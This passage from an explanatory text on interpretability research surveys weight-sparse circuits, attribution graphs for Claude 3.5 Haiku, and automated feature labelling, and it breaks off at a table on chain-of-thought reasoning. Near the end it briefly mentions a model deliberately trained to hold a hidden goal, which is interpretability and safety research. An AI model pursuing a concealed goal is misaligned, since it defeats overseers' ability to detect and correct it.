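Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have a describable purpose outside any chosen task. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. A rule passed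 if the first restoration recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance and the second at most 25 per cent. Rules that applied to more than half of all positions didn't count.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held reliably on new text |
|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

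The sparse models do much better than the dense ones, but most of their nonzero weights have no such rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but that count includes all the weights that are zero. Their rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. On the other hand, the rules were limited to nearby tokens, so the test misses weights that respond to meaning or to distant text.

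How well a rule describes a weight can depend on which tokens the rule may refer to. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes a closing quote less likely while the string is still open. No rule about the current token alone could describe this, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The best such rule scored −0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the best rule that could also refer to the eight preceding tokens scored 0.83.

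### Counting brackets

A Python list such as `[1, 2, 3]` ends with one bracket, while a list inside a list ends with two. In the bracket-counting task, the model has to choose between `]` and `]]`, which is a single token in its vocabulary. Gao and colleagues draw the circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges, and describe three steps:

1. An opening bracket activates three residual channels, which one value channel adds up to form a bracket detector.
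2. An attention head gives every token the same attention, so it writes the average of the detector over the whole text to another channel. The researchers read this average as the depth of the list.
3. A second head compares the average with a threshold. Only if the average is high enough does the head write a signal that favours `]]`.

The average is a poor measure of depth, because it depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. With an invented threshold of 0.07, the circuit would behave as follows:

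| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]`, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]`, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then found them in the model. An unmatched bracket in a comment made the model end a flat list with two brackets. On long nested lists, the unpruned model failed more often to predict the second bracket as the depth channel's activation fell.

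This makes the explanation fruitful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, which is better evidence for it than a low loss on the original task. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They might use the same mechanism, or small models might just generally get worse as lists get longer, which someone could have guessed without a circuit. The link to one particular channel is harder to explain by such a general decline.

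This diagram omits more than the string diagram does. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, with another 1,217 edges, after concluding that these mostly amplify existing signals. To compensate, the researchers scaled up two of the remaining activations.

They tested one of these simplifications by replacing what a later attention layer adds to the depth channel with a fixed multiple of what the earlier layer had written. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token across all their Python text, while deleting the addition raised it by 0.004. They warn that rescaling can hide other work that the omitted parts do, although they think this is unlikely here. A checker who sees only the seven nodes has to trust the simplification or repeat the measurement.

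### Items per step

People can relate about four things at once, and neither circuit clearly exceeds this at any step:

| Step | What the reader has to relate | Items |
|---|---|---|
| String, step 1 | opening token, detector, type | 3 |
| String, step 2 | detector, attention, type, output | 4 |
| Brackets, step 1 | opening bracket, detector | 2 |
| Brackets, step 2 | number of brackets, number of tokens, average | 3 |
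| Brackets, step 3 | average, threshold, output | 3 |

The first bracket step has only two items because the reader can treat the three channels and their sum as one detector. A reader who wants to check that sum has to relate five items. To predict the failure on long lists, the reader has to combine the last two steps and relate the number of brackets, the number of tokens, the threshold and the output, which is again four items.

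The string circuit has more nodes than the bracket circuit, but they hardly make it more difficult to follow, because most of the extra nodes only mark where a component reads or writes. The total number of nodes is therefore only a rough guide to a circuit's difficulty. If the researchers had kept the 48 MLP neurons in the bracket circuit, however, the reader would have had to weigh dozens of contributions at once in the final step.

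### What a small circuit costs

Gao and colleagues interpreted three of their 20 circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple. Each took about one researcher-day, including the time to remove leftover nodes and test the description of each node with activation patching. Before that, the pruning program had made 256 attempts to find good settings for each combination of model and task. At one day per circuit, one person would need about 40 years to interpret circuits for 10,000 behaviours.

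The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. When the variable first receives its value, one head copies the variable's name onto the token for that value. When the name comes up again, a second head attends to a token carrying the same name and copies the type from it. The circuit's seven attention channels have 100 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers call the circuit only partially interpretable and doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task.

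Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that their nonzero weights are scattered, which makes them a poor fit for the fastest units in an Nvidia H100 chip. Those units multiply whole blocks of neighbouring numbers and are about 16 times as fast as the chip's general-purpose units. Gao and colleagues expect that models of this kind will never match the most capable ones. In a forum post called *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the computation needed for training "a terrible cost" that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

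In a comment on Leo Gao's forum announcement of the paper (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper acknowledges that, even on optimistic assumptions, the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large, and that people might need automated tools to understand them. It also acknowledges that some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

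Limiting how many neurons are active takes fewer resources than limiting how many weights are nonzero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active at a time. They estimate that a model needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to go from 64 active neurons to 8 without losing accuracy.

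For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", one language model gives "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. A circuit of 11 neurons preserves 95 per cent of that probability, and removing those neurons from the full model leaves 20 per cent. Some of the neurons respond to single words such as "for", others respond to hunger or named characters, and the rest promote verbs. For 14 of 15 other prompts, fewer than about 50 neurons reached the same level, with a median of 12.

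Each of these circuits explains only one prediction, whereas the string circuit covers every input of its type. Each of the 11 neurons also connects to all 256 residual channels, so together they have more than 5,600 weights. A person can read the neurons' labels but can't check by hand how the weights produce the behavior the labels describe.

### Small, readable and possibly wrong

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments with two-layer models trained on short stories. The first task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". The second was a simplified version of the indirect-object task, and the third was to choose between a full stop and a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the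 three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked interpretable, but four experiments suggested that they did not describe what the models were doing.

The first experiment used a task that no model would have learned. After a sentence about a man, the right answer was "is", and after one about a woman it was "when". Pruning still found a circuit that gave these answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, so a search that optimises only for the right answers may well find a combination that produces them by accident.

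In the second experiment, Drori compared an attention head in the full model with the same head in a pronoun circuit. In the full model, the head attends strongly to the name. The circuit contains no queries or keys, so its head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because it keeps only value channels that are active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. A reader of the circuit would wrongly conclude that the model's head averages over the sentence.

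Third, some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One node's activation was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Labels based on activations in the pruned model can therefore be wrong for the original model, which is the one people want to understand.

The last experiment tested the circuits on new inputs. In sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned with examples in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave it 81 per cent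 on average. These circuits had learned the wrong rule, and which rule a run found depended on its random starting point.

Part of the explanation may be the rescaling step between a transformer's components. Suppose a hundred nodes each make the correct token slightly more likely, and a circuit keeps three of them. With most of the residual stream gone, the rescaling multiplies what is left by a larger factor, so the three nodes have as much influence as the hundred did. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another.

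Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but leaves open whether sparse training is promising. The experiments also differ from OpenAI's in important ways. Drori used smaller models and set omitted activations to zero instead of their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, though they would require about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

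One commenter on the post, who seems to have worked on similar pruning, called the evidence of changed roles "very crisp". The zeros surprised them, because their own experiments had usually given smaller circuits with averages. Another commenter reported similar problems with circuits made from pieces of weight matrices, and recommended random or adversarial partial ablations, which can expose omitted parts that cancel out.

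Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this. Their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, and in early tests they found resampling much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They argue that the difference is tolerable because unnatural activations should usually make a circuit look worse than it is, and because they also showed that the circuits are necessary. The first argument is weak when a search tries many combinations and keeps the best, because the search only has to find the rare cases in which unnatural activations help.

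The criticism affects the sixteenfold reduction more than the two circuits above. That figure is an average over circuits that the pruning program selected for low loss and small size, and Drori's nonsense circuit had both. Drori recommends checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits when the pruning method also rewards faithfulness. The bracket circuit has stronger support because it predicted mistakes in the unpruned model. The string circuit's channel tracks quotation marks throughout ordinary code, which is some evidence that its label is right for the full model too.

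### Bridges to ordinary models

Even a faithful circuit in a sparse model explains a model that nobody uses. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model together with bridges to an existing dense model. A bridge translates the activations at one depth of the dense model into those of the sparse model and back. During training, they ran hybrids that begin in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and adjusted the sparse model until the hybrids gave the same predictions as the dense one. Each hybrid crosses only once, so training did not cover most of the 256 possible mixtures of attention and MLP parts from two four-layer models.

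They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model in two experiments. In the first, the input contained a double-quoted string. They set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote, translated the change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that distinguishes other lines from those that begin with words like "while" and end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

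These experiments show that the dense model has something that corresponds to the sparse model's quote type, and that the bridge can be used to find it. The dense model may still compute the quote type differently, since another mechanism could leave the same information in the same place. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important subjects, such as deception, because covering everything a frontier model does would be too expensive. Drori also trained sparse models with bridges, but none of the reported results used them.

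Others have made an existing model sparse without training a second one, but the result is not always simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from trained image classifiers. The remaining weights separated more clearly into groups, but the circuits for recognising each class used at least as large a share of them as before. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continued training models to make their attention sparse. In GPT-2, the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by only about 40 to 50 per cent. The paper describes this as expected, because the aim was to reorganise the computation. A correct explanation of the sparse version can therefore be wrong about the original.

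In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues stay closer to the original weights. They replace a weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices chosen to have nearly the same effect. This creates a row of new units between the two matrices. Each unit reads from a few channels and writes to a few others, and researchers can ablate these units like neurons. Yan and colleagues applied this method to one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small.

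Replacing all 48 matrices let small errors accumulate, and the loss on ordinary text was 3.90. After the researchers trained the nonzero values further, it fell to 3.44. A sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights, which they trained from scratch by OpenAI's method, reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. On the indirect-object task, removing the circuit they found in the sparse model hardly reduced performance, or even improved it, while removing the circuit from the converted GPT-2 harmed performance. The researchers used their own circuit-selection method for both models, so this is not a direct test of OpenAI's pruning method.

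The converted model still only approximates GPT-2, and its circuits are not yet easy to read. For a task that involves comparing numbers, Yan and colleagues drew only six of the circuit's highest-ranked units. Four of the six seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, judging by the 20 places in a short sample of text where each was most active. A reader can learn from the diagram what some of the units may stand for, but she cannot follow the computation from input to answer as she can in the string circuit.

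## What is left out when a trace of a large model is cut to a readable size?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains this answer with a diagram of a few labelled boxes, which most people could follow in under a minute. Two chains of arrows lead to "say Austin", one from "Dallas" through "Texas" and the other from "capital" through "say a capital".

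The researchers made this diagram by cutting down an attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and their estimated effects on each other and on the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method step by step. Building the graph leaves out some information, and making it readable leaves out more.

### Replacing neurons with features

Because single neurons are hard to label, the researchers first replace the MLPs with a transcoder. This is a separate network trained to imitate an MLP's output from the same input, using as few active units as possible. Its units are the features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

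The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. On an average token, 235 of them are active, and these reproduce the MLP outputs with an average error of 21.7 per cent. The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens, so at that rate about 2,350 features would be active.

Such errors add up when the features replace all the MLPs at once, because each layer then receives slightly wrong input from the layers before it. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with 10 million features on an 18-layer research model. The replacement model and the original agreed on the most likely next token for 50 per cent of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

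Cross-layer features also shorten the chains a reader has to follow. The average path from input to output has 2.3 links, compared with 3.7 for transcoders whose features write to only one layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer graph shows a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph merges into features in layer 1. But the single-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of its computation.

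### Freezing the attention patterns

The transcoder replaces only the MLPs. For the attention heads, the researchers record how much attention each head pays to each token on the prompt, then treat these amounts and the rescaling between components as constants. The graph can therefore show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to a particular token.

The part left out is sometimes the whole explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". Models can make this prediction with an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promotes the answer "Sally", and leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

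Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active just after the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They report many cases in which frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless".

One way to explain an attention pattern is to split each match score into contributions from pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. The query and the key are each a sum over the features at their token. If two features contribute 2 and 1 to the query, and two others contribute 3 and 1 to the key, the score is (2 + 1) × (3 + 1) = 12, which splits into four pairs worth 6, 2, 3 and 1. With 235 features at each token, each score splits into about 55,000 pairs, and every head computes a score for every pair of tokens it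 can compare.

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has since developed graphs that include attention. Visitors to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, can generate them. These graphs address the largest gap in the original method, but someone still has to cut those pairs down to as many as a person can read.

### Error nodes and what the scores measure

Error nodes make up for the transcoder's mistakes. If an MLP adds 10 to some channel of the residual stream and the features account for 8, an error node supplies the missing 2. With error nodes and frozen attention, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.

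The match holds only as long as nothing changes. Suppose a researcher suppresses an earlier feature, and the part that the features account for falls from 8 to 5. The graph predicts a total of 7, because the error node stays at 2. In the original model, the part that the features don't account for might change too, so the total might not be 7.

Error nodes have no inputs and no meaning a person can read, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, with the request's letters and capitals scrambled, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

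Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the words of the prompt rather than from error nodes, when each path is traced all the way back. The completeness score is the average share of each node's inputs that don't come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

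For example, suppose an output gets 60 per cent of its input from feature F and 40 per cent from an error node, and F gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes. The output has a share of 0.6 and a weight of 1, and F has a share of 0.5 and a weight of 0.6, so the completeness score is (0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5)/1.6, or about 0.56.

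The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph for this prompt has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With single-layer transcoders, the completeness score is almost the same (0.78), but the replacement score is only 0.37. A reader who sees only the completeness score could therefore miss how often the trails end in error nodes.

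Neither score measures what freezing attention leaves out, so a graph like the one for "Aunt Sally" could score well on both and still omit the mechanism.

### Turning activations into edges

Once attention and rescaling are fixed, the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a weight. Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 on a "say Austin" feature. The edge between them then has a value of 3. If another feature contributes 2 and an error node contributes −1, the total is 4. The "say Austin" feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold.

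A person could check any one of these sums, but there are far too many to check them all. The 2,350 active features in the Dallas example form about 2.8 million pairs. Roughly half of these could be edges, because information flows only from earlier layers to later ones and never back to an earlier token. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can have millions of edges.

The graph also leaves out every inactive feature, even though a feature can matter because something switched it off. Some features in Haiku represent being unable to answer a question, and they are active by default. When a question is about a well-known person, such as Michael Jordan, features for known people suppress these default features. The graph for the Jordan question shows neither the default activity nor the suppression. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with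 prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

### Pruning by influence on the output

To decide what to keep, a program estimates how much each node influences the output. It ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. It then multiplies the edges along each path from a node to the output, as in the example with feature F, and adds up the results. By default it keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80 per cent of the total influence, then keeps the edges that account for 98 per cent of what remains.

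Pruning a trace typically divides the number of nodes by about 10 and the number of edges by about 500. At those rates, the trace for the Dallas prompt would keep roughly 235 nodes and 3,000 edges. A person who spent ten seconds on each edge would need about eight hours to go through them all.

Ameisen and colleagues show how the choice of threshold affects one graph, for a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group":

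| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the scores only slightly, but pruning it from 137 to 55 lowers completeness by 0.13. Pruned nodes count as errors in these scores. The researchers chose the default level of pruning by hand as a compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph manageable, and they call the choice arbitrary.

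Many pruned graphs are much larger than this one. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar method to FLUX.1, a model that generates images. With the same thresholds, the median graph for a feature of the image has 310 nodes and 16,297 edges, which the paper calls a "small interpretable size". Someone who spent ten seconds on each edge would need about 45 hours to check the graph.

Smaller graphs depend more on how the program ranks features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compares several ranking methods on cross-layer transcoders for two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Methods based on estimated influence perform about equally well when they keep 400 or more features, but their performance differs at the smaller sizes a person might read.

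A simpler way to rank features is to ablate them one at a time and measure the effect. In the same study, this method could rank only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama. Ablating any of the others on its own had no effect, apparently because many features are backups for one another.

The transcoder's training also affects what remains in the trace. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations published a joint review of this work in August 2025. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues recommend training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. Graphs made this way had higher replacement scores than graphs of the same final size from sparser transcoders that needed no pruning.

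### Grouping features by hand

A graph with 235 nodes still has too many parts for anyone to keep in mind, so the researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes" and name each one. For a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and spellings. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the researchers combine the three into one supernode.

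The prompt determines which differences between grouped features are safe to ignore. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to Texas law and government. The legal part hardly matters for the question about Dallas, but it might matter a lot for a question about a court. A reader who sees only a group's name, such as "Texas", can't tell what the group contains.

The labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for arithmetic features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found many mistakes in the labels they had based on examples of ordinary text. For instance, they had thought one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most other subjects have no complete list of cases to check against.

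Even a label that fits every example can suggest a more general feature than the model has. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a box labelled "say during" would stand for different features on different prompts.

The researchers tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the groups they needed. A year later, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which traces a model that processes images and text, still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

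The last step is to choose which groups to draw. Ameisen and colleagues often leave out parts they consider necessary but boring, such as features that indicate only that a prompt is about arithmetic. For this reason they chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the finished diagrams account for. The completeness scores above apply only to the pruned graphs.

The diagram for the Dallas question mainly shows a two-step inference, but the graph also has direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, a shortcut the model seems to use alongside the two steps. Haiku also has a feature that makes "Austin" less likely just when it is the expected next word, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. Someone who knew only about the two-step inference would not expect the shortcut or this feature.

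These omissions make the diagram easy to follow. Its hardest step combines "Texas" and "say a capital" into "say Austin", so the reader has to relate only three things.

### Which arrows the researchers tested

Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas diagram by changing groups of features inside Haiku itself. They chose and named the groups before measuring any effects.

| Change to Haiku | What the diagram predicts | Result |
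|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" does not | As predicted, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" does not | As predicted |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The answer is no longer a capital | The model gives other kinds of words |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The answer becomes Sacramento | Sacramento |

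For the last test, they took the California features from a prompt that mentions Oakland instead of Dallas. The result is the best evidence for the middle step. If Haiku had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the state features should not have produced the capital of California.

Other results in the table are weaker evidence than they look. To suppress a feature, the researchers hold the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer and keep the attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this nearly guarantees that any direct effect in the graph will appear. If A has an arrow to B and B has an arrow to C, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, so the real test is whether C and the answer also change.

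The researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activation, because setting them to zero had too little effect on the answer. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

These tests support the order of the main steps and the separation between finding the state and asking for a capital. They do not test the thousands of individual edges or show how much the two-step route and the shortcut each contribute to the answer.

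Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B for a similar prompt about Dallas. "Texas" features became active before "say Austin" features, and the model also had a shortcut. Two models trained by different companies can share this pattern and still differ in every finer detail.

### Does the diagram describe Claude or its replacement?

The transcoder learns to imitate the MLPs' outputs, so it could produce the right outputs by a different computation than theirs. A diagram would then describe the replacement model correctly but be wrong about Claude. Ameisen and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but hope that broad training data and the need to match every layer make it less likely. They mainly respond by using the graph only to suggest mechanisms, which they then test in the original model.

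This reply works for the mechanisms they test. To see how far it might extend to the rest, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graph's estimates. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put all the effects in the right order. Some of this agreement probably comes from direct effects that the procedure nearly guarantees.

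They also made the same change in both models and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the directions of the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew over the following layers, and the sizes of the changes sometimes became completely wrong. An arrow between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of arrows, which needs to be tested separately.

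Addition shows how the choice of features can change the explanation. Other researchers have found that language models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral where one full turn can represent ten, and add them by combining positions on it. The attribution graphs instead show something like a table, with separate features for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. In the joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry.

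The two accounts can both be true. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as coarse and precise versions of the same method, and each feature's response to every sum is recorded. But someone who saw only the table would not guess that the numbers lie on a spiral.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* raises a similar concern about GPT-2. When the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it must choose a number above 11. The graph contained sensible features that promote larger numbers, but also one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with this task. Goodfire concluded that the method finds real structure but may divide the computation differently from how the model does.

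One way to avoid the problem is to use the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues tried this, ignoring weakly active neurons, but the resulting graphs did much worse than graphs built from transcoder features on every measure they used. By contrast, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of the published case studies with neurons and reports analogous results. A neuron's meaning is still usually harder to state than a transcoder feature's.

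The difference between features and neurons may also be smaller than it seems. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined up to 200 attribution graphs for each of nine transcoders and found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons. In early layers, at most 33 per cent of the features in the graphs were near-copies, but in one transcoder for Qwen 3 14B the share was 63 per cent in the middle layers and 53 per cent in the late ones. The transcoder can't have invented a feature that copies a neuron, so the objection is weaker for those parts of a graph.

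Matching the model's output more closely does not guarantee a better graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues continued training a GPT-2 transcoder to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### How often it works and how long it takes

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this hard to quantify. The published cases are successes, and even these show only a small part of what the model does. The researchers also did an extra round of pruning on the published graphs, marking nodes of interest to keep.

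A trained person can often spot the key mechanisms of a successful graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. Testing it takes longer. Anthropic reports a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. If failed and successful attempts each took two hours, the researchers would spend eight hours, or four attempts, for every prompt they could explain, before any tests.

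All that work explains how the model produced one answer. The graph for 36 + 59 traces how Haiku reached 95, but researchers have to compare many such graphs to learn how it adds in general. The circuit for closing a string in a sparse model took about one working day and covers every input of its type. Nobody has a comparable circuit for Haiku, which is a far more capable model.

The success rate matters most to someone who wants to know whether a model is hiding a dangerous goal. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of a hidden goal in a model that Anthropic had trained to have one. But they warn that their method would quite likely miss an important computation in another model, so finding nothing suspicious in a graph is only slight evidence that a model is safe.

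## Can sentences take the place of a trace?

People can read and understand the sentence "The model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas" in a few seconds, without training. Even the diagram that researchers drew from the attribution graph for this answer relies on short English labels, so one might skip the graph and ask for the sentence directly. Researchers get such sentences by describing single features, by reading what a model writes before it answers, or by training another model to put activations into words.

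### Predicting activations from a description

A transcoder for a large model has far too many features for people to label, but language models can write the labels, and other language models can score them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early version of this procedure. Its features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. The procedure has four main steps:

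1. A program records how strongly a feature responds to each token in 50,000 fragments of web text, on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. GPT-4 proposes a description of when the feature is active.
3. GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments. Five contain very high activations, and five are random fragments in which the activation varies.
4. The correlation between the predicted and the real activations is the score, usually called the simulation score.

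This resembles the simulation task that Lage and colleagues gave to people, except that the reader is a language model and one feature replaces the whole set of rules.

Suppose a feature responds to European capitals. In a test of eight words, its activation is 9 on "Paris", 8 on "London", 8 on "Rome" and 0 on the other five. The predictor gives 10 to every word that fits the description and 0 to the rest.

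| Description | Score if one of the other words is "Texas" | Score if none of them is a place |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| "European capitals" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "places" | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The description "Paris" is too narrow and scores badly in both tests. "Places" is too broad, but it loses points only if the test includes a place that does not activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) criticises simulation scoring for this reason. The usual tests concentrate on text that activates the feature, although such text makes up less than 0.01 per cent of the relevant contexts.

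That paper proposes cheaper tests that include inactive text. *Group-SAE* (2024) explains two of them. In detection, a model reads a feature's description and decides which whole passages activate the feature, while in fuzzing it identifies the individual tokens that do.

The mix of passages still affects how impressive a score is. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the judge ten random passages and four that activate the feature. If the feature is inactive in all ten random passages, a judge who marks every passage inactive is right 71 per cent of the time. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test, in which a model reads a description of at most 20 words and sorts 50 documents by how strongly each activates the feature.

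Some features may have no good description. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined 141 features of a model that predicts protein structure. The test was to pick out the one example in five that did not belong with the others. Results were better than chance at the usual 5 per cent level for 61 features, whereas about seven of the 141 would reach that level by luck. The sample left out the most frequently active features, hardly any of which had clear meanings in an earlier comparison. Protein features may be harder to recognise than features of English text, so the share that pass could be higher for a language model.

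Labels can also be wrong in ways that a good score hides. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that some of the features that best predicted particular properties of a text had incorrect automatic labels, and that some seemed unrelated to the property they predicted. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes a problem called feature absorption. A feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. The label "starts with L" then looks right in almost every test but is wrong about "lion", and a reader can't tell this from the label. The same paper found that transcoder features get higher detection and fuzzing scores than sparse autoencoder features, which is mildly encouraging for attribution graphs.

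Even an explanation with a perfect score describes only when a feature is active, not how it affects later features. For example, two features could both respond to European capitals but have opposite effects on the next word.

### When written reasoning carries the computation

Many language models write intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like a trace in plain English. It can also be part of the computation, because the model reads its earlier words as it produces the next ones. Once it has written "4 + 17 = 21", it can reuse the 21 instead of computing it again.

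For hard problems, models depend heavily on this text. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports how two open models did on a set of mathematics problems with and without written reasoning:

| Model | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
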